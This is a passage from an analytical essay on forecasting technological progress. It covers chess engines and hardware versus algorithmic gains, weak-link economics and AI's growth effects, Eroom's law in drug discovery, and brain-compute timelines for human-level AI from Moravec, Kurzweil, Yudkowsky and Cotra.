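The unit hardly matters for many forecasts, such as when a machine will cross a stated threshold. A program that passes Kasparov in 1997 does so whether performance is measured in Elo, odds or share of points won, because rescaling an axis never changes the order of the points on it. Such a forecast is therefore safer than a claim that progress is linear, exponential or slowing down, which can depend on the unit. Other users need a unit that matches their decision. Someone planning a match needs the odds, and an electricity company needs to know how many degrees off a temperature forecast will be. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten shows that converting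 a smoothly falling error rate into the value of each decision can produce a sudden step, because the machine adds no value until it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

He also expected chess ratings to level off soon in either unit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a wrong move once in a hundred and a game lasts fifty moves. About half of that player's games then contain no mistake, and even a perfect opponent can only draw those. The player therefore scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, whose rating is at most about 200 points higher. Princeton CITP used research on error rates to put the ceiling near 3,600. The best programs were rated between 3,400 and 3,500 and were gaining about 50 points a year, which left a couple of years of growth.

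That was in January 2018. The developers of Stockfish, the leading program, reported in 2026 that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and version 19 up to another 44. These figures come from games between versions of the same program, which tend to exaggerate gains. For versions 3 to 13, such games gave a total gain of 631 points, while an independent rating list that compared many programs gave 379. If recent gains are inflated to the same degree, each new version gained fewer than 30 points. Ratings from different lists also have different starting points, so we can't use them to tell whether Stockfish has passed Felten's 3,600. But progress did not stop by 2020, so although a ceiling must exist, the estimate of when programs would reach it was too early.

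### Better programs on old computers

The regression credits computing power with everything that improved alongside it, including algorithms, but moving programs between machines can separate these effects. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, the LessWrong contributor Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, by limiting how many positions it could search. It still matched Kasparov's level at the speed of a 486, an ordinary home PC of 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to reach that level in 1997. Hippke estimates that better algorithms were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. The test simulated the old machine but left memory at modern levels, which probably overstates the gain slightly. Thompson and colleagues cite this finding in their account of chess, although their regression attributes only 12% to everything except computing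 power.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, estimated how much of the progress in computer chess came from faster hardware. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a Pentium PC from 1994, while Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 on a PC from 2020. Hippke ran Rebel on the newer hardware, which let it examine about 200 times as many positions per move, and played it against Stockfish 1,911 times. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which puts its rating 941 points below Stockfish's, at about 2,689. The faster computer had therefore closed 274 points of the original 1,215-point gap. On this comparison, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress and better algorithms for 77%.

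The regression line predicts a gain of 242 × log₁₀ 200, or about 557 points, from a 200-fold increase in computing power. Rebel gained half of that. The exact share is uncertain because eighteen draws are not many and the two starting ratings come from different lists. But like the estimate from successive changes, this result suggests that with the program held fixed, a tenfold increase in computing power is worth closer to 100 points than 242, at least for an old program on a modern machine.

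Over a shorter period, hardware looks more important. Between 2013 and 2021, a good home PC became about eight times faster, and Hippke found that this closed 189 of the 379 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. To catch up completely, the older version needed 32 times the computing power. Hippke's explanation is that every program gains less from each further doubling of speed, so old programs benefit little from machines much faster than those they ran on. A percentage for hardware's share of the progress is therefore misleading unless the period is given. Each generation of chess programs follows a flattening curve, but the line through the whole history stayed straight because programmers kept replacing the program, much as Kurzweil's line crosses a series of hardware technologies.

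Progress also can't be divided between hardware and algorithms as cleanly as the percentages suggest. Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow machines, where no method can do much, so some algorithmic progress only helps once the hardware is fast enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the same may hold for language models. Other improvements help immediately on existing computers. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Someone who forecast when phones would reach that level by extending the growth of computing power since Deep Blue, without allowing for better programs, would have predicted a date that was much too late.

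### Learned models of proteins and weather

The protein-folding data include a change of method. Two of the five systems on Thompson and colleagues' line, AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 from Google's DeepMind, learned to predict shapes from proteins whose structure was already known. They also used a great deal of computing power, so the line can't separate the effect of the new method from that of the extra computing. The amount of computing for the first AlphaFold is also a guess, four times the figure for a similar system.

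In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues report what happened when Rosetta@home, a project that spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of computers, gave its established method more computing power and changed nothing else. Their table shows a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 per tenfold increase on the hardest proteins and 0.6 to 0.8 on easier ones. The text of the appendix gives figures ten times as large, but the table's standard errors fit the smaller ones. If the table is right, the gain on the hardest proteins was about a twentieth of the 6.7 points implied by the line through all five systems. The old method scored in the low 30s on those proteins. At that rate, no affordable computer would have raised it to the scores near 90 that AlphaFold 2 reached in the 2020 contest, even allowing for the different proteins involved. By 2025 the contest's assessors regarded the folding of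 single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, as nearly solved, so this score now has little room to rise, whatever happens to computing power.

Weather forecasting had no such break in the data, which end in 2017 and cover only models that calculate atmospheric physics. Learned models predict the next state of the weather from patterns in decades of past records. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics model in February 2025. It reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025, NOAA introduced a learned global model that needs 99.7% less computing power than its conventional one. NOAA found the learned model better at predicting many large-scale weather features but worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

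According to the old trend line, cutting NOAA's computing power by 99.7% should have raised the error of three-day temperature forecasts by about 0.8 °F, undoing more than a quarter of the progress since 1972. A forecaster who relied on that line in 2017 would have seen a bigger supercomputer as the main way to improve forecasts and missed the method that needed less computing power.

The learned models still depend on the older computing. They train on records that physics models helped to reconstruct from scattered observations, and most start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model has prepared. Training also takes far more computation than a single forecast, so the relation between computing power and performance now depends on which computation one counts. Performance has jumped off its old line when plotted against the computation in each forecast,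 but plotting it against training computation starts a new line with only a few years of points.

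## From better performance to economic value and human welfare

A thousandfold improvement in one product does not normally make people a thousand times better off, even if the improvement is real and everyone can afford it. As a good becomes cheap, people may spend a smaller part of their income on it, and further improvements then matter less to them. Most products are also useful only with other things, which may improve slowly. A weather service can run its model a thousand times faster, but a farmer who learns that hail is coming still has to cover the crop by hand. Covering the crop is a weak link, a necessary step that limits the benefit of fast improvement elsewhere.

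### A thousandfold rise in one input

Suppose that output Y depends on a fast-improving input X, such as computing, and on everything else, Z:

Y = 1 / (0.3/X + 0.7/Z)

Both inputs start at 1, so Y is also 1. If X rises to 1,000 and Z stays the same, 0.3/X falls to 0.0003 and Y becomes 1/0.7003, or about 1.43. The thousandfold improvement in X raises output by 43%. An unlimited supply of X would raise output hardly any further, because the term 0.7/Z would remain.

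If the market is competitive, the price of each input equals what one more unit of it adds to output. One more unit of X adds 0.3Y²/X². Multiplying this price by X and dividing by Y gives X's share of spending, 0.3Y/X, which falls from 30% to about 0.04%.

| X | Output | Share of spending that goes to X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.4% |
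| 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.04% |

On a logarithmic chart of X, the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1 to 10, but it adds only 0.4% to output. If X doubles every two years and Z grows by 2% a year, output grows by about 12% a year at first but only 2.5% a year a decade later, because X is by then so abundant that more of it adds little.

All of this follows from assuming that X is a poor substitute for Z. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is ½ in the formula above. If X halves in price relative to Z, buyers increase their use of X relative to Z by a factor of 2^σ. With σ = ½ that is only 41% more, so they spend less on X than before. The general formula is

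Y = (0.3X^r + 0.7Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and the result of a thousandfold rise in X depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Share of spending that goes to X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 7.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 104 | 93% |
| Unlimited (X can fully replace Z) | 301 | 99.8% |

So if machines can do both the slow and the fast parts of the work, the argument from weak links no longer holds.

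The example is also pessimistic because it keeps Z fixed. Suppose that 30% of workers produce X, 70% produce Z, and anyone can do either job. If work on X becomes a thousand times as productive, nearly everyone can move to Z, and output roughly doubles instead of rising by 43%, though this is still far less than a thousandfold gain.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The price of computing had fallen exponentially for decades, yet American output per hour had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. People came to call this the productivity paradox.

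One reason is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Even in 1990 they made up only 0.7% of the value of American private capital, according to figures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015). Productivity growth did speed up soon afterwards. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that information technology contributed about 0.8 percentage points of the 1.6% annual growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1995, 1.5 points of the 3.1% from 1995 to 2004, and 0.6 points of the 1.6% from then until 2012.

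These contributions made up between 40 and 50% of productivity growth in every period, so Solow's remark no longer describes the data well. But the boost lasted only about nine years, while transistor counts kept doubling. Anyone forecasting productivity from the growth in transistor counts would have expected the boost to continue.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Charles Jones, who shows that American income per person has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2% a year. Electricity, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers all arrived without changing that rate for long. Jones notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The abstract of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*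 (Jones, 2026), gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed every great invention just to keep growing at a steady 2%, so the steady rate doesn't show that each one made little difference. If it did need them all, a forecaster should expect the next one to prevent a slowdown, which is a real benefit even though the growth rate would stay the same.

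Inefficient software also uses up some of the growth in computing power before users can benefit from it. In *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* (Rosenbauer, 2026), the founder of a computing company complains that a machine from thirty years ago, with a millionth of the computing power, could have done almost everything his text editor does. He blames Wirth's law, the observation that software becomes less efficient faster than hardware improves. His claim seems fair for text editors, but it would be hard to defend for video games or protein folding.

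In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) cite computers' share of income in American private business as evidence of poor substitutability. They report that the share rose from 3.7 to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The formula predicts such a fall when the elasticity is below 1.

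Household spending shows the opposite pattern. Nordhaus finds that information-processing equipment for consumers rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% of consumption in the decade after 2000, while its relative price fell by about 10% a year. This fits an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25. He calculates that the shift added only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth, because the share was so small. If a fast-improving good started at 2% of spending, high substitutability would take many decades to transform an economy.

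### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus of Yale tried to find out whether such a transformation had begun. He defined an economic singularity as the point at which output grows by more than 20% a year. In his model, capital in the form of information technology improves quickly and can readily replace labour. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. He worked out what should happen to the American economy beforehand and compared it with the data:

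| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fast | It shifted slightly away from them, lowering consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly less after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Its share rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
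| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate, relative to wages | They fell by 1.4% a year from 1960 to 1990 and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
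| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 1.8% a year before 1990 to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

For the positive results, Nordhaus extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels his model associates with explosive growth. Capital's share of income would reach the required level, about 80%, around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of capital would take more than a century to reach its required level. Later data do not bring the date for capital's share of income closer. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2120.

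These tests are good evidence that no acceleration had started by 2014, but weaker evidence about when one might start. Nordhaus extends capital's share along an ordinary straight line, but in his own model the share rises slowly at first and then much faster. A commenter on the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of recent data and rely on strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy, but still accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity. Based on such economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% but still consider an early one possible.

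### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP values goods at their market price, so a free map or search engine adds nothing to it directly. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that GDP missed a very rapid rise in productivity as a result. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and if free tools help an airline use its planes better, GDP counts the gain in the airline's output. The missing benefits would therefore have to come mostly from consumers' use of the technology.

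Nordhaus estimated two of them in the 2015 working paper, but seems to have made arithmetic mistakes in both. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. If official statistics understated the yearly improvement of these products by 10 percentage points, which he considers an upper limit, they would understate productivity growth by 0.25 percentage points a year, rather than the 0.025 he gives.

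To value free internet services, Nordhaus assumes that 245 million adults each spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise have done. This comes to about $400 billion a year, or roughly 2% of GDP. Nordhaus gives $135 billion, or 0.7%, apparently because he divided by three twice. The corrected figure adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth when spread over the twenty years from 1995.

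Even after these corrections, the missing benefits come to at most about 0.35 percentage points a year. Productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004, so the missing benefits would explain less than a quarter of the slowdown. They would explain even less if official statistics had left out as much in earlier periods. The economist Robert Gordon argues that earlier statistics left out more, because indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics were worth far more to their first users than their price.

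Better health may be the largest benefit of this kind. Conversable Economist suggests that faster medical research could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth, if it gave them decades more of healthy life. Most of that value would never appear in GDP. Jones warns that weak links, which slow down benefits, may also speed up harm, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain. This warning applies to welfare more than to output. A system that was superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system.

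### Cheaper research tools and more expensive drugs

Drug discovery shows what can happen when some parts of a process improve exponentially and others do not. In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and colleagues described "Eroom's Law", named after Moore spelled backwards. The number of new drugs that the American regulator, the FDA, approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, automated chemical screening and computer modelling of molecules became far cheaper or faster, and sequencing costs at times fell faster than computing costs.

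In drug development, a modest fall in the success rate can outweigh any improvement in the search for promising chemicals. Suppose a company spends $10 million to find each chemical and $90 million to test it in patients, and one in ten works. Each successful drug then costs $1 billion. If finding the chemicals became free, each success would still cost $900 million. If, in addition, only one in twenty worked, each success would cost $1.8 billion.

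The success rate depends on how well laboratory tests predict results in patients. Scannell argues in a later review, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that better prediction is usually worth more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many chemicals. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the quality of chemicals follows a bell curve and a company picks the one with the highest laboratory score. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, the best-scoring of 100 chemicals will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 10,000 chemicals raises this to 1.9, while testing the original 100 with a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 2.0.

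Scannell argues that prediction got worse partly because of the industry's past success. Companies found good drugs for diseases where laboratory tests predicted well, such as bacterial infections and high blood pressure. The patents on those drugs expired, and generic versions took over, often at around a tenth of the branded price. Generic drugs rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%. A new antibiotic or antidepressant has to compete with cheap ones that already work, so companies concentrate on diseases for which the laboratory tests are poor, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. Companies also gave up some productive but unethical methods, such as experimenting on patients as freely as researchers could in the 1950s.

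Part of the decline in research productivity therefore results from better medicine. Patients still benefit from old drugs, but the measure counts only new ones. It also counts every approval equally, although the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were worth far more than a typical new drug.

The trend ended around 2010. The FDA had approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until then, and the number roughly doubled over the following decade. Approvals per dollar recovered modestly, but far too little to reverse the hundredfold fall. Each new drug also had fewer eligible patients on average, because companies were developing more treatments for rare diseases. Scannell thinks modern genetics helped, since it is easier to design a predictive test for a disease caused by a single faulty gene. Cheap sequencing therefore did contribute eventually, but only where it helped researchers design more predictive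 tests.

For the same reason, he expected AI to have a modest effect on the industry in the near term. AI was making the fastest progress in chemistry, which was already relatively easy, and the biological data needed to predict a drug's effect on patients were poor. His evidence runs to about 2021, so it can't show how much current systems help. Any newer claim that AI helps should rest on more drugs succeeding in human trials, not on companies finding promising chemicals faster.

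### Smil's "Moore's Curse"

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil makes a broader complaint about forecasts that take electronics as their model. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, he argues that Moore's Law has given people unrealistic expectations of other technologies. He calculated how fast some of the processes on which modern life depends have improved:

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
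|---|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | +2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam-driven generators | 20th century | +1.5% | 47 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 years |
| Miles per gallon, new American cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years |

A quantity that grows 2% a year increases 2.7-fold in 50 years, while one that doubles every two years increases about 34 million-fold. If food, steel and transport limit the production of what people need, the slower rate is the better guide to living standards.

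Smil's examples do not support his conclusion that everything outside electronics improves slowly. Most of them are efficiencies, which have physical limits. A power station can't turn more than all of its heat into electricity. Costs have more room to fall. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year for decades, and Smil includes them among the products that benefited from progress in electronics. Solar power is thus an example of a fast technology replacing a slow one, which is the way around weak links that the formula allows. Smil also considered expectations of self-driving electric cars unjustified, but these cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

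### How soon could machines replace the slow parts?

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate how fast this kind of replacement could raise growth across the whole economy. They begin with an extreme case in which machines perform some tasks infinitely well and everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

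With s = 0.3 and σ = ½, this gives the 43% in the earlier example. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at the same elasticity. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, is about a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and by about 240% at 0.75.

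The choice of elasticity therefore matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, since some of the measured substitution comes from automating additional tasks. This is reasonable for the past, but the studies cover machines that could each do only a few kinds of work, so they may not be much use for judging AI systems that can do many.

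In Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth since 1950, most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated nothing more after 1950, productivity would have grown at least 87% less, even with the same improvement in existing machines. These numbers are uncertain because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines were doing in each year. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

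They then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in private business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast case begins at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy is not yet on that path.

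A few tasks that people must always do would completely change the long-run result. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If such tasks account for 5% of costs and the elasticity is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by only about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

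Some readers consider even the faster simulation too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a version in which the fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the model's structure. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice research should concentrate on bottlenecks, where inventors can earn the most. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in them. That would remove the model's main brake on growth, the slow improvement of human labour.

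Digital workers are a serious objection where the bottleneck is cognitive, and they would make high substitutability much more plausible. But they can't rewire a building, so physical work would also need robots that improve. The argument about incentives is less convincing as a general rule. In drug research, everyone knows better laboratory models of disease would be valuable, but Scannell explains that companies underinvest in them. Once early trials in patients show that a biological mechanism works, competitors can use that knowledge without having paid for the model that led to it. Coey admits it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them.

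Economists disagree even about the next ten years. In the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points after questioning some of his data choices. Over a decade, AI would raise productivity by at most 1% under the first estimate and by about 7% under the second.

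### AI output, prices and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Programmers adopted AI early, so software development is the obvious place to look for an effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The formula with an elasticity of ½ would turn a 180% increase in coding into a 30% increase in releases if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release. The remaining cost might come from deciding what to build, testing it and fixing mistakes. This calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest effect they found, not the average. The downloads are a stronger reason to doubt that value can be inferred from activity, although a company's internal software could save it money without anyone downloading it.

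Falling prices for AI need similar care. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The cost of a finished piece of work is

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate + cost of human work

If tokens become ten times cheaper but a newer system uses five times as many to reason through a problem, the computing cost only halves. If the computing for a task costs $1 and a person spends $10 worth of time explaining the task and checking the result, even free tokens would lower the total cost by only 9%. Work by Zhu and by Gundlach and colleagues shows that the price per token has fallen faster than the price per completed task. A chart of token prices therefore exaggerates how quickly AI is becoming cheaper for its users. Better reliability can be worth more than a price cut, because more attempts succeed and people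 spend less time checking the results.

The revenue of AI companies is the best evidence for the optimistic side. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. A single source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. All of these figures are unaudited, and annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not a full year's actual revenue. But even if the highest figures are wrong, OpenAI's annualised revenue has at least doubled since 2025.

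Customers are unlikely to pay this much for something with no value to them, though they may be paying for experiments they later abandon. Rosenbauer doubts that customer-service agents, spreadsheets and simple programming can create enough demand to pay for a trillion-dollar chip factory. So far revenue has grown much faster than his argument implies. The two companies' reported revenue is still equivalent to less than 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries, so it could keep growing quickly for a while without adding much to overall economic growth.

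In the example at the start of the section, spending on X shrinks as X becomes cheaper. Spending on AI has instead grown while token prices have fallen, so buyers are responding to lower prices and better systems by using much more AI. This may mean that AI can replace other inputs more easily than earlier computers could. It may also be typical of a new technology that is still gaining customers. The share of income that went to computers also rose in the late 1990s, before falling for most of the next 25 years.

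## From hardware growth to human-level intelligence

A machine that could do every part of a job would not have to wait for slow human steps, so the economic forecasts depend heavily on when such machines arrive. To predict this from hardware trends, a forecaster must estimate the amount of computing power at which a machine should match a person. The brain is the only working example of human intelligence, so most forecasters have estimated its computing power and predicted when computers would match it.

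### Moravec's forecast for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood its computations better than those of the rest of the brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec worked on robot vision and knew that a program needs about 100 operations to do the same at one point. This gives

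10^6 points × 10 per second × 100 operations = 10^9 operations per second

He estimated that the whole brain has the computing power of about 10,000 retinas, or 10^13 operations per second. Extrapolating the growth of computing power, he concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The two dates imply that the price of computing halves about every 18 months, since a 10,000-fold fall in price over 20 years requires a little over 13 halvings.

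A forecaster can be very unsure about the brain's computing power and still feel fairly confident about a date calculated this way, because even a large error in the estimate changes the date relatively little. If the true figure were 100 times higher, computers would need between six and seven more doublings, which would take about ten years at 18 months each. A 1,000-fold error would move the date by about 15 years.

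The hardware arrived on time, but human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. In a 2021 critique of such forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, gave 2008 as the year the hardware actually arrived. The fastest machines reached that level sooner. Japan's Earth Simulator ran at over 3 × 10^13 operations per second in 2002, though it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Moravec's cheap machine was also early, if a graphics chip counts. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 6.5 × 10^13 short-number operations per second for each $1,000 of its price.

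Moravec's calculation counted the operations needed to run a mind but left out those needed to produce it through training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A machine running at 10^13 operations per second would have needed about 1,000 years to do this, and GPT-3 was well short of human level. Yudkowsky points out that the omission, though it looks obvious now, was reasonable in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program, perhaps adjusted a few values, and ran it. Long, separate training phases became normal only after neural networks became dominant in the field.

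In 1997, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 operations per second and expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s.

### Kurzweil's dates for hardware and software

Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second. In 2001 he calculated that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049, and that the 2049 amount would cost one cent by 2059. These forecasts assume a good deal of acceleration. Computing power per dollar would have to double about every nine months from 2023 to 2049, and about every seven months from 2049 to 2059.

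Computing prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil expected. The H100 provides, per $1,000 of its price, about 1/300 of the 2 × 10^16 operations per second that he estimated would match a human brain. Closing that gap would take a little over eight doublings. If performance per dollar keeps doubling about every two years, $1,000 will buy that much computing around 2040. His hardware forecast was less accurate than Moravec's largely because he expected growth to speed up.

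Kurzweil was more careful about software than about hardware. *One Half of an Argument* (2001) gives 2020 for the hardware needed for human-level intelligence, around 2030 for the software and perhaps 2040 or 2050 for the singularity. It defines the singularity as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) both predict that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The second book puts the singularity in 2045.

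Kurzweil based his separate date for software on brain research. He expected scientists to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and Kurzweil reported that the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year. He also argued that the brain's initial design can't be extremely complicated, because the human genome without its repetitions comes to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. The genome still produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, so most of the detail must come from growth and learning.

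The genome argument is a fair reason to think that a compact learning program could exist, but it can't be used to estimate how long people will take to find one. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil says a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is an ordinary one and the forecaster has checked that technologies exist to continue the growth without saturating. Brain scanning might meet both conditions, but its trend would also leave the date of human-level software unknown, because nobody knows how many doublings in scanning amount to understanding a brain.

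### Three unknowns and one graph

Yudkowsky's objection applies to both men. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things. The first is the computing power available, which is easy to graph. Another is people's knowledge of how to build minds, which is much harder to measure. The last is the function that links them, meaning the amount of computing power someone would need at each level of knowledge, and about this we know almost nothing. If H(t) is the available computing power and K(t) the state of knowledge, human-level AI becomes possible when

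H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where R is the requirement. Moravec had a good forecast of H and assumed that R was 10^13 operations per second.

Suppose that H doubles every two years and that the requirement today is a million times what is available, a gap of about 20 doublings. The date still depends on how R changes:

| What happens to the requirement | Years until hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 40 |
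| It halves every four years | 27 |
| It halves every two years | 20 |
| It halves every year | 13 |
| One discovery within the next decade cuts it 10,000-fold | 13 |

All five rows use the same perfect hardware forecast. The starting gap of a million is also only a guess, and a gap of a billion would increase the number of years in the first four rows by half.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the brain's computing power is a poor guide to R. A machine might need less, partly because chips work differently from brains. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't always possible. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy per computation as physics requires. But engineers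 who don't know how to build a mind might need far more computing power than the brain has, and no amount helps if they lack a method that can use it.

Yudkowsky compares Moravec's method to reasoning from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts. The comparison is a little unfair, because a count of operations at least measures something that brains and computers both do. Yudkowsky gives Moravec a better defence in the imagined conversation that forms his critique. Moravec argues there that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power should not find it too hard to produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that engineers in 1988 should then already have been able to match the vision and agility of a spider, whose brain is far smaller than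 a person's, but they could not.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risks, circulated a long draft report that tried to estimate the missing terms. The report, usually called the biological anchors report, forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system would not have to match people at every task.

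Her main calculation starts with a neural network about as powerful as a brain, running at around 10^16 operations per second. It has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From experience with smaller networks, she estimated that training one of this size would take about 10^13 examples. The total also depends on how long the network has to work before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes one second, then

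10^16 operations per second × 10^13 examples × 1 second = 10^29 operations

Predicting the next word in a text gives an answer almost at once, while a task such as running a scientific project might take days. The total is 10^32 with a thousand seconds per example, and 10^35 with a million seconds, or about twelve days.

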